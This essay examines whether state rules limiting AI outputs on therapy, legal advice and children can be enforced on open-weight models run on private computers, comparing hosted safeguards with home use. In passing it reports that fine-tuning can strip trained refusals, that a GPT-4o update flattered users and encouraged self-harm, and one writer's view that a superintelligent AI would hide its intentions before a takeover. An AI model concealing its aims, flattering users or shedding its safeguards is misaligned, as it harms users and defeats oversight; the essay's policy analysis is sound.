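# Whether limits on what AI may say can be enforced on open models run on private computers

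## Rules on AI outputs and models run on private computers

An output rule is a legal limit on what an artificial intelligence (AI) system may say or produce. Several US states have passed such rules since 2025, many of them for chatbots, which answer questions in ordinary language. Most people use a chatbot through a hosted service, the best known being ChatGPT, from the US company OpenAI. The model, which is the trained program that generates the text, runs on the company's servers and exchanges messages with the user over the internet. Some developers also publish their models for download, and anyone with a good enough computer can run one at home with no company in between. Whether a state can enforce an output rule in that home is contested, and the answer depends on some details of how hosted and downloaded models work.

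### What output rules forbid

Some output rules keep chatbots out of licensed professions. *How states could effectively ban ChatGPT* (Scribner, 2026) gives two examples from mental health. Illinois bars AI from independently treating patients or making therapeutic decisions, though it allows limited administrative and supplementary uses. Nevada prohibits AI systems from posing as mental-health providers. A New York proposal, *Senate Bill S7263A* (New York State Senate, 2025), would cover many more professions. According to *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice* (Yolin, 2026), it would also cover legal advice, and the test is whether a "substantive" answer would count as unlicensed practice if a human gave it. The bill is still in the Senate Rules Committee.

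Other rules limit how chatbots behave with children. In October 2026 New York's governor signed a law that bans a dozen "unsafe" features in companion chatbots when they talk with someone under 18 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). These include pretending to be human, encouraging self-harm and lewd conversation. Companies must also check users' ages by several methods, at least one of which does not rely on a government ID (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

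Criminal law banned sexual images of children long before generative AI existed, and the ban applies to people, whatever tool they use. AI companies repeat it in their own terms of use. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid such material "whether or not any portion is AI generated", and the company reports apparent cases to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

These rules differ in what an enforcer has to know. An abuse image is usually enough evidence by itself, but the text of a reply shows very little of what an enforcer needs to apply the rules on children or professional advice. Rules on children depend on the user's age, so the same flirtatious reply can be lawful for a 40-year-old and unlawful for a 14-year-old. Rules on professional advice depend on the state where the user is, and often on whether a licensed human is responsible for the answer.

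Output rules, which govern what a model says in a conversation, are also distinct from rules on how companies train and test models. The main example of such training and testing rules is the European Union's AI Act. According to *AI Goes Off the Grid* (2025), a review of how locally run AI affects regulation, the Act requires developers of the largest general-purpose models, those above a threshold of about 10^25 arithmetic operations in training, to evaluate them, attack them deliberately to find weaknesses, and document the results. In September 2026, California similarly required chatbot developers to assess a model's risks to children and submit to an independent audit. A regulator can check duties like these at the company, without reading anyone's conversations.

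### Weights, and who holds them

Training produces a very large set of numbers called weights. According to Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma in *Untangling AI Openness*, training code running on specialised chips processes the training data and creates the weights, which combine with the model's underlying structure and a written system prompt to form the complete model. For practical purposes, anyone who has the weights and a program to run them has the model.

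An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. People often call such models "open-source", but the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* also requires all the necessary code and data. Nobel and colleagues criticize the Trump administration's AI Action Plan for treating the two terms as the same, and argue that each component of a system can be more or less open. The distinction matters less for rules on outputs than it does elsewhere, because a person can get answers from a model at home without the training data they would need to study how it was made.

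An open-weight model is private when a person runs it on their own computer for their own use. The same weights can also run in a hosted service. OpenAI released the open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b under a permissive licence in August 2025. A company can offer either model to thousands of customers while a student runs a copy on her own computer.

### One question on a hosted service

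A New York tenant whose landlord has just told her to get out might ask an AI, "Can my landlord make me leave by Monday?"

The right answer is almost certainly no. Once she has lawfully occupied the apartment for 30 days, with or without a lease, the landlord needs a court judgment and a warrant of eviction to remove her (New York State Unified Court System, *Illegal Lock-outs*). The officer who serves the warrant must then give her at least 14 days to move (LawHelpNY, *What do I need to know about illegal evictions?*). The details vary elsewhere, but Nolo, a publisher of legal guides, states that lock-outs without a court order are illegal in every US state. If an officer served her with a warrant two weeks ago, though, she may well have to leave on Monday. A good answer therefore has to address her particular facts, and the more it does, the more it resembles legal advice rather than general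 information.

Today a hosted service will usually answer her. OpenAI's policies forbid customers to build or offer tools that give other people tailored advice requiring a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved, but this is a term of a private contract. When the company adopted an earlier wording in 2025, the law firm Baker Donelson pointed out in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* that users could still ask the model legal questions. If New York had enacted its bill and the company behind the chatbot wanted to comply, it could step in at seven points.

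An account lets an AI company remember a user, estimate their age and block them. On ChatGPT, OpenAI further restricts sexual content and gore for users it believes are under 18, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on a family of models it released in July. Parents can also link their account to a teenager's and adjust the settings.

A service can also usually tell roughly where a user is connecting from. Scribner notes that OpenAI could use location-based restrictions to change ChatGPT in a single state. For example, the company could turn off eviction advice in New York but leave it on in New Jersey.

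The service puts its own text, called the system instructions or system prompt, in front of the tenant's question before sending both to the model. The tenant normally never sees this text. It might tell the model to give New Yorkers the number of a legal aid office and nothing else. The company can rewrite it whenever the law changes, without retraining the model.

An input filter then screens the question. It is typically a classifier, a smaller model that sorts text into permitted and forbidden. Traditional classifiers learn from thousands of labelled examples and usually have to be retrained when the policy changes, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*. The newer gpt-oss-safeguard works directly from a written policy, so an operator could in principle give it the text of a new state rule.

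The model itself then processes the question and may refuse to answer, because developers train models to decline certain requests. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) gives the example of instructions that could meaningfully enable violence. This safeguard is in the model's weights, and it is a strong tendency to refuse, not a guarantee. To see how the largest GPT-5.6 model would behave without the filters around it, OpenAI had it rewrite the last reply in a sample of past ChatGPT conversations. The company estimated that about 8.6 replies in every 100,000 would break its harassment policy. That rate is low, but it comes from conversations with ordinary users, few of whom were trying to get past the refusals.

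If the model begins to answer, an output filter can still cut it off. For the two larger GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI uses classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and can intervene while it generates a reply. OpenAI also scans certain conversations and blocks unsafe text in real time.

The last safeguard is the company's logs, which automated systems search for patterns that no single message would reveal. Trained staff review what the systems flag. They can close the account and look for others belonging to the same person, and the company notifies the police if they see an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. For child abuse images, too, human experts look only at what a classifier has flagged, according to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse*. The stakes are lower in the tenant's case, but the logs would still let the company, or a regulator with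 a court order, find out whether the chatbot had given her legal advice.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which covers preparations for a later model, summarizes the company's approach as refusals trained into the model, system-level classifiers, and detection afterwards. The classifiers and detection depend on the company running the service.

### The same question at home

The tenant could also download an open-weight model, disconnect from the internet and ask again. She would need only the model's weights, a free program to run them and a computer powerful enough for the model she picks.

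| Safeguard | Hosted service | Private model |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Company can estimate age, suspend or ban | None |
| Location | Company can apply one state's rule in that state | None |
| System instructions | Company writes them and can change them at any time | User writes them, or leaves them out |
| Input filter | Company screens the question | None, unless the user installs one |
| Trained refusal | In the weights; company can retrain or replace the model | In the weights, as they were on the day of the download |
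| Output filter | Company can stop the answer midway | None, unless the user installs one |
| Logs | On the company's servers | On the user's own disk, if anywhere |

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that once the weights are released, attackers could retrain the models to bypass their refusals, and OpenAI could neither add protections nor revoke access. In some settings, developers and businesses that want the protections of OpenAI's hosted products will have to replicate them. OpenAI titled the document a "model card" instead of its usual "system card" because a system card covers a model together with the safeguards around it, and other people build the systems that use gpt-oss.

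The trained refusal that remains is also poorly suited to enforcing an output rule. The model has no access to the user's account or location, so it cannot identify New Yorkers unless they say where they live. A developer who wanted the weights alone to satisfy New York's rule would have to make the model refuse tenants everywhere. New laws also don't change copies of the model that people have already saved. Users can remove trained refusals by further training, though how easily they can do so is a separate question.

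The owner of the computer can add safeguards. A parent may want a filter on the family machine, and *AI Goes Off the Grid* proposes a software safety layer that users could configure to their own needs. But users could also disable it, and the tenant who wants to know about Monday has no reason to install a filter that would keep the answer from her.

### Whom a law can address

A legislature that wants to stop the answer can place a duty on any of several parties:

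- The developer trains the model and releases it or its weights.
- The distributor is the channel through which weights reach users: an app store, for instance, or Hugging Face, the main website for downloadable models.
- The provider offers an AI service to other people.
- The user types the question.
- The device maker builds the computer, its chips or its operating system.

One company can fill more than one of these roles. OpenAI is both the developer and the provider of ChatGPT. When the tenant runs gpt-oss at home, OpenAI is only the developer, and there is no provider.

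The terms used in statutes do not exactly match this list. EU law also uses "provider" for many developers. New York's bill uses "proprietor" for whoever owns, operates or deploys the chatbot, and Yolin notes that this excludes outside developers who only license the technology. In the bill as first introduced, the definition begins with "any person". Read literally, that might cover the tenant with her private model and make her liable to herself for its bad legal advice.

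To enforce a rule, the state needs someone the rule binds, a way to detect breaches, and an effective penalty. New York's law on children and chatbots provides all three for hosted services. It binds the companies behind companion chatbots. The attorney general can learn of a breach through a parent's complaint, an investigator posing as a child, or a demand for the company's records. The penalties Levy lists, which include damages, shutting down the chatbot and destroying data, would hurt a business with customers in the state. If any of the three elements is missing, the others have little effect. For example, it may be easy to prove that a volunteer abroad who publishes altered weights under a pseudonym has broken a rule, but the state has nobody to fine.

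Many real arrangements fall somewhere between ChatGPT and the disconnected computer. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from early 2025, needs several servers in a data centre, but anyone can rent them. A person who does so for her own use has no provider in the ordinary sense, though the rental company has her account and payment details. *AI Goes Off the Grid* mentions chatbot apps that help people manage high blood pressure and can work offline. The maker of such an app writes the system instructions and can build in filters, but the conversations may never leave the phone. A law firm that puts an open-weight model on its own office server for clients to consult is also a provider, even if no AI company helps run it.

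## The argument that output rules cannot be enforced on private computers

The tenant who disconnects her computer and asks a private model about her eviction seems to be out of any regulator's reach. People who think so rarely set out every step of the reasoning. In its strongest form it has six premises:

1. No provider takes part when a person runs a private model for her own use.
2. A forbidden answer on her computer leaves no trace that an outsider can see.
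3. To find such answers, the state would have to search homes or watch the computers in them.
4. Nobody can recall weights once a developer has released them.
5. Users can remove or switch off whatever safeguards come with the weights.
6. Private models are good enough for their answers to matter.

The first three premises imply that output rules cannot be enforced against the user. The next two imply that building the rules into the model would not work either. The last premise matters because a legislature could ignore a gap in enforcement that led only to useless answers.

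### How well the premises hold

If nobody else runs the model, there is no provider, so the first premise is true almost by definition. But most output rules address people who offer AI to others, so without a provider there may be no violation to enforce against. The Illinois law forbids anyone to "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer" therapy to the public in the state unless a licensed professional conducts it (Rinehart, *Illinois Bans AI Therapy. Questions about Enforcement Remain*, 2025). A man in Chicago who talks to a private model about his divorce is not offering anything to the public, so he hasn't broken this law. New York's bill is harder to interpret because it defines a proprietor broadly. Artificial Lawyer, in *New York’s Anti-AI Bill Looks Like Protectionism* (2026), quotes a statement that the bill "holds AI companies liable when their products harm New Yorkers", which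 does not sound like a rule for private users. The criminal ban on sexual images of children, however, applies to a person at home as much as to anyone else. For advice and therapy, much of what looks like an enforcement problem is a matter of whom the law covers.

The second premise, that a breach leaves no trace, has good support from people who want breaches to be traceable. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) states that after a download there is no central point from which a developer can observe how people use, adapt or pass on the model. It lists some partial substitutes. A developer can build in a watermark, a hidden pattern in the model's output that software can later recognise, or a fingerprint that links altered copies to the original. It can also study abuse of comparable hosted services, monitor altered models that people publish, and share incident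 reports. These methods may reveal kinds of misuse, but none would let a regulator detect that a particular New Yorker had received legal advice from a model. Download counts don't help much either. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report over 3 million downloads a month for gpt-oss-120b, but this figure doesn't show who ran the model or what they asked it.

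Outsiders can find some outputs because users share them. A tenant might paste a model's reply into a letter to her landlord, or a man might send someone an abuse image he has generated. The premise that outsiders cannot see outputs is strongest for advice and companionship, where the user usually reads the answer and doesn't share it.

Bahrad Sokhansanj, the engineer and lawyer who wrote *AI Goes Off the Grid*, gives the fullest statement of the argument about searching homes. In the journal version, *Local AI Governance* (Sokhansanj, 2025), he argues that the authorities would have to monitor personal computers to tell legitimate private use from harmful use, and that this would be impractical and violate individual rights. This seems right as an objection to blanket monitoring, but police can search one person's computer without monitoring everyone's. A tip from a former partner, or a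 file on a suspect's phone in another case, can justify a warrant for one computer. In the tenant's case, the police would lack such a lead, because she got what she wanted and is not going to report herself.

The fourth premise is true of copies. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120b. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the old one. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b. Distributors can do little more than make a model harder to find. Sokhansanj recounts that Hugging Face quickly took down a model that its maker had trained on a notoriously hateful web forum, but people could still download it elsewhere. He adds that one copy on a memory stick is enough to get a model past China's national firewall.

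Companies may stop releasing new open-weight models. *Open Weight Durability* (2026), an essay on whether the supply will last, calls such models "not an inevitability". They are very expensive to train, and the essay attributes their existence to present conditions: overinvestment in AI, the lead that OpenAI and Anthropic have over everyone else, the prestige of open releases, and lax regulation. It says a Chinese company whose models beat the best American ones would probably stop giving them away. If releases did stop, the existing copies would remain but slowly go out of date. For example, if New York changed its 14-day eviction notice, a 2026 model used in 2036 would still describe the old rule unless the user pasted in the new statute.

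There is little sign so far that open-weight releases will stop. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released an open-weight model called Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, according to *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026). A letter supporting open weights, organised by Microsoft, followed on 24 July. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) counts 235 companies among the signers, including NVIDIA, Amazon and OpenAI, which signed later.

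Users can easily disable separate filters, and Casper and colleagues write that enough further training can undo the safeguards in any model. For many output rules, though, users hardly need to remove safeguards, because the unaltered model will answer anyway. In May 2025 Sokhansanj tried a few requests on hosted services and on models running on a MacBook. The hosted services refused to write election disinformation, except for the chatbot of the French company Mistral, which wrote some about American elections but refused to do so about French ones. The models on the laptop generally complied. They mostly refused requests for violent political content, except for a copy whose refusals somebody had already removed. Sokhansanj says that the exercise was not rigorous, but it suggests that removing safeguards matters mainly for outputs that developers everywhere train their models to refuse,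 which do not include eviction advice.

The last premise is about quality, and people often fail to distinguish the best open-weight models from those that fit on a personal computer. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models are 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, but many of these open-weight models need a data centre. Sokhansanj writes about models that fit on a personal computer and says they are also "just months" behind, with weaknesses in complex reasoning and long documents.

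A stricter output rule also lowers the standard that private models must meet to be worth using. While ChatGPT answers legal questions, a private model has to compete with it. If a rule stops ChatGPT from answering them, a private model only has to compete with whatever other help people can get. *New York's AI "professional advice" bill*, an essay against the bill, points out that in 2010, 98% of New York tenants in eviction cases went to court without a lawyer, and that for many people the alternative to AI is a web search or nothing.

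### The weak conclusion and the strong one

The argument can be given a weak or a strong conclusion. The weak one is that an output rule does not bind private use, either because the statute never covered private users or because the state has no practical way to apply the rule to them. The premises support this conclusion well, except where outputs leave the private computer or somebody complains.

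The strong conclusion is that the rule is therefore pointless. This does not follow, because a rule can miss private use entirely and still change what most people get from AI. Suppose that a rule makes hosted services withhold a forbidden answer from a share *c* of the people who would otherwise have received it. Suppose also that a share *s* of those people switch and get the answer from a private model instead. The rule then reduces the number of people who get the answer by

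*c* × (1 − *s*).

If providers comply well enough for *c* to be 90%, and 5% of the people affected switch, the reduction is 85.5%. If 90% of them switch, it is 9%. These numbers are only illustrations, but they show that the strong conclusion needs a seventh premise, that most of the people whom the rule restrains would switch. None of the six premises gives a value for *s*. The premise about quality shows only that switching would be worthwhile, and people often don't make worthwhile changes to how they use their computers.

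The strong conclusion could also be true while *s* is small, if a few people do most of the harm and those people switch. This is plausible for abuse images or bomb instructions, where the people the law is meant to stop are highly motivated. It is much less plausible for legal advice, because a legislature that bans AI legal advice is worried about ordinary people who believe a wrong answer, and there is no particular reason to think they are the ones with a private model.

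A low value of *c* would also weaken a rule, but for reasons unrelated to private computers. The easiest way around Illinois' ban on AI therapy, for example, is a hosted service, so Popular Science's *Illinois’ ban on AI therapy won’t stop people from asking chatbots* does not support the strong conclusion, though its headline sounds similar. Rinehart notes that OpenAI does not market ChatGPT as a therapy app, yet many people use it as one, and it is unclear how the law applies to it. A legislature could fix that by redrafting the law, but no redraft would give a regulator access to the tenant's disconnected computer.

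### The deterrence sum

Economists often model deterrence with a short sum:

expected penalty = chance of detection × penalty.

A person who cares only about money will break a rule whenever the breach is worth more to them than the expected penalty. Illinois can fine violators of its therapy law up to $10,000. Suppose that New York set the same fine for private users who get legal advice from a model, and that it caught one breach in 100,000. The detection figure is illustrative, since nobody has measured it, though it does not seem obviously too low for something that happens on a disconnected computer. The expected penalty is then

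$10,000 × 1/100,000 = $0.10.

An expected fine of ten cents would not deter the tenant from asking about an eviction. If the answer is worth $50 to her, the state could deter her only by catching one breach in 200 or by raising the fine to $5 million, which no court is likely to impose for such a question.

The calculation is very different for a provider, because anyone can open an account and question its chatbot. Suppose the chatbot's filters stop 95% of forbidden answers, and an investigator asks it 100 forbidden questions in an afternoon. If each question is an independent trial, the chance that at least one forbidden answer gets through is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4%. On average, the investigator would collect five. If each counted as a violation with a $10,000 fine, the provider would face $50,000 in fines.

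New York's bill would let users sue, and it would make the provider pay their legal fees if the violation was wilful. *New York's AI "professional advice" bill* warns that a lawyer could automate the search for violations with a program that puts questions to chatbots across New York and flags each "substantive" reply. This may well be a fair objection to the bill, but it also concedes that violations are easy to detect.

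Providers seem to respond to the threat. Rinehart reports that an app called Ash, which advertised itself as "the first AI designed for therapy", was blocking users in Illinois within about a week of the governor signing the therapy law. Illinois did not need investigators to get this result. Its regulator will act on complaints, according to the Daily Herald, a newspaper in the Chicago suburbs. In *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*, the law firm Perkins Coie says the New York bill might lead companies to filter or abandon legal and health chatbots.

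This calculation leaves out people who obey a law because it is the law. It also assumes that users judge small risks accurately, though a single prosecution in the news might frighten many of them. Both simplifications make private users look harder to deter than they are, but the expected penalty is only ten cents, so these effects would have to be large to change the conclusion.

### Who holds which version

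Sokhansanj's two papers come closest to stating the argument in general terms, though the second softens the wording. *AI Goes Off the Grid*, which he posted in June 2025, claims that restrictions on access and use can no longer be enforced "without" central commercial providers. The journal version, a month later, replaces "without" with "solely through". This leaves room for other methods of enforcement, which the earlier wording implied would not work. The difficulty of tracing misuse of private models, which hinders regulators, also limits direct evidence of harm. The journal version adds this limited evidence as a caveat and extrapolates from the risks of AI in general.

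Neither version of the argument reaches the strong conclusion. Sokhansanj thinks top-down regulation generally fails for private models, and wants to replace it with governance by the people who make and use them. Communities of developers would set standards for labelling AI content and enforce them through reputation. Volunteers would watch public software projects for dangerous models. Developers and users who took reasonable precautions would get a legal "safe harbor" from liability for harms they could not have foreseen.

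The safe harbour is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. *AI Goes Off the Grid* states that the invisibility of local AI makes enforcing liability "a non-starter", yet a shield against lawsuits helps only someone who might be sued. It could influence a company that publishes a model under its own name, but the tenant, who already has no reason to fear a lawsuit, would gain nothing from it.

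In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger on AI and psychiatry, accepts the argument's premises about weights. He writes that open-weight AI is "outside centralized control" by design and that anyone can download a model and retrain it to hack. He discusses hacking, terrorism and AI systems that turn against people, but not therapy or legal advice. Alexander is neutral on whether to ban open weights. He doubts they will last but opposes spending political effort on a ban now.

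His reason is political. He thinks people resist even the smallest sacrifice to prepare for a disaster, then overreact once one has happened, so campaigning early makes sense only when the first warning would come too late. He thinks this is true of a takeover by superintelligent AI, which would hide its intentions until it was ready, but not of crime committed with open-weight models. He expects criminals to do some billions of dollars of damage, after which "everyone will panic and ban open-weights AI". He expects much the same with bioterrorism, since AI would make attackers twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective, though he admits that progress might be too fast for a small attack to come first.

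Alexander evidently thinks a ban could do some good, so he does not hold the strong conclusion even for the gravest harms. He does not discuss the difficulty that a ban after the first disaster would not recall the weights that had caused it. The ban could still stop the release of newer and more capable open models, and he believes the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open-weight ones, which would give defenders some advantage.

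In a comment under *New York's AI "professional advice" bill*, a critic of advice bans imagines unscrupulous lawyers who install an open model on their own machines, ask it a forbidden question and sue the developer. The critic fears that the law would reach private copies too easily, at the developer's expense. It is unclear whether a court would allow such a suit, because the bill exempts some outside developers. But a private user who wants the violation discovered is an exception to the second premise.

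### Whether a ban pushes people to worse tools

Some critics argue that the rules are harmful as well as useless, because they drive people from supervised tools to unsupervised ones. Gomes (2026) makes the most developed case in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. He writes about restrictions on open-weight models themselves, but his reasoning also applies to rules on what hosted models may say. If people lose access and get no supervised alternative, he expects them to turn to informal channels and to providers outside Western regulation. Auditors, who can now see some of this activity, would then see very little of it.

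Gomes's evidence shows that displacement happens, but not that people switch to private models. In a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using public AI tools that their employer had prohibited. Those employees had moved to hosted services. Gomes also cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted AI chips, but this is evidence about well-funded hardware buyers and has very little bearing on tenants.

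A suicidal user who switches from a hosted service to a private model might no longer get the number of a crisis line. But users who switch also gain privacy, because nobody else keeps a record of what they tell the model.

People might also end up with no AI at all. *New York's AI "professional advice" bill* opens with a man whose wife had a stroke some years after gastric bypass surgery. He used AI to check her new medications and learned that the body normally absorbs one of the main drugs in the part of the intestine that her surgery had bypassed. He told her doctors, who adjusted the treatment. The essay warns that a ban could take this kind of help away from people who have no doctor or lawyer to call.

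This is a serious objection to the bill, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the bill is pointless. People lose the help only if the rule works on them. If everyone who wanted the help switched, they would still have it, perhaps at lower quality. A critic can consistently say that the rule fails with some people and harms others, and that may well be true, but the more people it fails with, the fewer it harms.

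### Opposite policies from the same premises

One response to the premises is to drop most or all output rules. Sokhansanj leans this way when he prefers voluntary standards to mandates. Anyone who reaches this position from the six premises alone has assumed that many people would switch to models on private computers. Others could reach it without mentioning private computers, for instance by arguing that the rules do more harm by blocking useful advice than good by preventing bad advice. The essay on New York's bill takes a middle position and would keep a rule against operators who claim to be licensed or fake a credential.

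Others conclude that if nobody can recall a model once its weights are out, the law must act before release. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *AI #179 Part 2* (2026) that a safety bill cannot let anyone create any model they like and put it on Hugging Face so long as it is "open". Stout complains in his subtitle that AI policy "keeps regulating the wrong thing", and describes the fight as less about what AI can do than about who may build, copy and distribute it. The case for controlling releases also depends on how much harm a model could do. If it could help someone make a biological weapon, the risk from a few private users may be enough to justify control. Blocking a release to stop tenants from getting legal advice would be extreme, because it would deny the model to everyone for every purpose.

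Policymakers could also accept that private use is out of reach and concentrate on providers. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI at the point where people use it, and found that major providers already run the necessary technology commercially for fifteen of them. He warns that this holds only if the company running the model cooperates and the user is not especially capable. His ratings exclude private computers, which he treats as a limit on what such methods can cover. Concentrating on providers makes sense if most people will stay with hosted services, but the strong conclusion depends on the opposite assumption.

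Gomes looks for a fourth way in hardware, using chips that can attest to what they are running. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching group fast.ai, has argued for regulating applications instead of models. All of these people could agree on the six premises and still disagree about policy, because they differ on how many users would switch and how much harm those users could do.

### Laws that people break in private

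The usual reply to the strong conclusion is that many laws still work in public even though people break them in private without being caught. Professional licensing is the nearest example. A retired neighbour who reads a tenant's eviction notice and tells her what to do may be practising law without a licence, and the authorities are unlikely to find out. Few people would conclude that the state might as well let anyone open a law office. Licensing still determines who can advertise, charge fees and appear in court, and most people who pay for legal advice pay someone with a licence.

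In IGPA's *Q&A with Sara Gerke*, an interview with a policy institute at the University of Illinois, law professor Sara Gerke grants that patients can still turn to ChatGPT for therapy-like conversations and that the Illinois therapy law "doesn't close every gap". But some apps have left the state, which she takes as a sign that the law is having an effect. Her evidence is about what companies offer. Finding out whether fewer Illinois residents now confide in chatbots would require a survey.

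The reply is weaker where private use can replace public use on a large scale. Around 2000, programs such as Napster let people copy music at home, free and with a few clicks, and millions did so. Copyright law still bound record shops and radio stations, but this did little to help record companies while customers were leaving the shops. The gap in the licensing rules stays small because few people have a neighbour who knows eviction law. But anyone with a suitable computer can run a private model, and if that became as easy as using Napster, output rules might lose much of their effect as people left the public services that follow them.

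## Regulating those who offer AI services to others

A supporter of output rules can accept nearly all of the argument about private computers but consider it irrelevant. On this view, output rules, like professional licences, are meant for people who serve others and were never meant to cover the tenant with her private model.

Whether the reply is right depends on the wording of each law, because a legislature that means to regulate businesses can still write a definition that covers people running models on their own computers.

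### Whom the laws bind

The Illinois therapy law fits the reply best, because it covers only therapy that someone offers to the public. The *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (House Bill 1806) defines therapy as services to diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental or behavioural health. "Improve" could cover a lot, but the Act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that do not purport to be therapy. A separate part bars licensed therapists from letting AI hold a therapeutic conversation with a client, detect emotions, or draft a treatment plan that they do not review.

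The law's stated aims also concern the market for therapy. IDFPR's *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), an announcement from the department that enforces the Act, lists protecting patients from unregulated products as a purpose. Rinehart points out that the governor also wanted to protect therapists' jobs. Neither aim has much to do with someone who talks to a model on their own laptop, unless they would otherwise have paid a therapist.

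Nevada's law covers more people than Illinois' but fewer chatbots, although Lopopolo (2026), in *U.S. states are all over the map*, writes that Nevada matched the Illinois ban. The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) binds an "artificial intelligence provider", defined as a person who "operates or provides" an AI system, and does not limit the ban to offers made to the public. A provider may not make available to a person in Nevada a system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional mental health care if a human did it. Nor may the provider claim that its system can give such care, or knowingly program the system to claim so. A general assistant that comforts a depressed user is probably lawful in Nevada, because nobody programmed it specifically for therapy, but its legality is much less clear in Illinois.

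The EU AI Act expressly excludes private users. *Article 2* exempts individuals using AI in "a purely personal non-professional activity" from the obligations of deployers, meaning those who use an AI system under their own authority. The definition of a deployer already leaves such people out, and so does *Recital 13*, part of the preamble that helps courts interpret the Act. The recital adds that using a system may affect people other than the deployer. The Act has no rule against AI giving legal advice or therapy. Its nearest equivalents are a ban on a few practices, such as manipulation that causes serious harm, and a duty to make sure people know they are talking to a machine. Its duties on developers of the largest models are separate.

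New York's law on children and chatbots, Senate Bill S9051B, applies to any person who "provides" a covered chatbot to a user. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) calls the product an "AI companion", but its definition covers any generative system that converses in ordinary language and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", which includes ChatGPT as well as virtual girlfriends. Operators must keep certain features from children, including flattery, statements framed as the chatbot's own opinions, and the use of personal or health information that the child gave more than twelve hours earlier. The law exempts customer-service bots and companies' internal tools.

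| Law | Binds | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois HB 1806 | Anyone who offers therapy to the public; licensed therapists | Department of Financial and Professional Regulation | $10,000 per violation |
| Nevada AB 406 | Anyone who operates or provides an AI system; clinicians | Division of Public and Behavioral Health; clinicians' licensing boards | $15,000 per violation; professional discipline |
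| New York S9051B (from January 2027) | Anyone who provides a covered chatbot to a user | Attorney general | $25,000 per violation, besides damages and destruction of data |
| New York S7263A (not enacted) | Anyone who owns, operates or deploys a chatbot used to interact with users | Attorney general | $15,000 a day |
| EU AI Act | Providers, professional deployers, importers, distributors | Mainly national authorities | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |

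The EU ceiling in the last row applies to the banned practices. For most breaches by deployers, the ceiling is €15 million or 3% of turnover, according to Agent Liability EU, a guide for companies that use AI.

The total fine depends on the unit of the penalty as much as on the amount. Suppose a chatbot breaks a rule in 200 conversations in one day. At $25,000 per violation, the fine could reach $5 million if a court counted every conversation. At $15,000 per day, it would be $15,000, and a company that carried on for a year would owe about $5.5 million. That would ruin many start-ups, but OpenAI could treat it as a running cost. A large company would probably worry more about a court order to stop, which New York's attorney general could also seek.

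Other states have passed similar laws. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted twelve companion-chatbot laws by September 2026. Those of New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine were due to take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to direct people who mention suicide to crisis services. The New York law they counted is older than S9051B, and Lopopolo reports that it also requires a companion chatbot to remind users every three hours that it is a machine. Connecticut also forbids a company to offer children a companion chatbot if the company could reasonably foresee that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions.

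Tobey and colleagues also found at least eight state laws on mental-health chatbots alone. By November, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) listed Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont along with Illinois and Nevada. Utah is not on the list because it allows the chatbots if they identify themselves as AI and their makers do not sell what users tell them. A company that files a thorough safety policy with the state also gets a defence against a charge of practising therapy without a licence. Colorado's law comes closest to the tenant's problem because it restricts chatbots from presenting themselves as attorneys, but it would not stop one from explaining an eviction notice.

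### How New York's advice bill changed

New York's bill S7263 would have stopped chatbots from explaining certain things, but it has changed so much that the usual description of it is out of date.

State Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced the bill in April 2025. The first text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), barred a chatbot's proprietor from letting it give "any substantive response, information, or advice" that would amount to unlicensed practice if a human gave it. The ban covered law and more than a dozen other professions, including medicine, nursing and architecture. Users could sue for actual damages, and a company could not avoid liability by telling them that the chatbot was not human.

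Oliver Roberts, who teaches law at Washington University in St. Louis, criticized this bill's wording in *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). The bill's title referred to chatbots "impersonating" professionals, but a company could break the rule even if its chatbot never claimed to be a lawyer and openly said it was a machine. The bill did not define "substantive" or "permit", so a company could not tell whether it would be liable for every output or only for those it should have prevented. Courts would have to imagine the chatbot as a natural person and then apply a section of New York's Judiciary Law written for natural persons. The bill also did not distinguish between a chatbot for the public and a tool that a lawyer uses inside her own firm.

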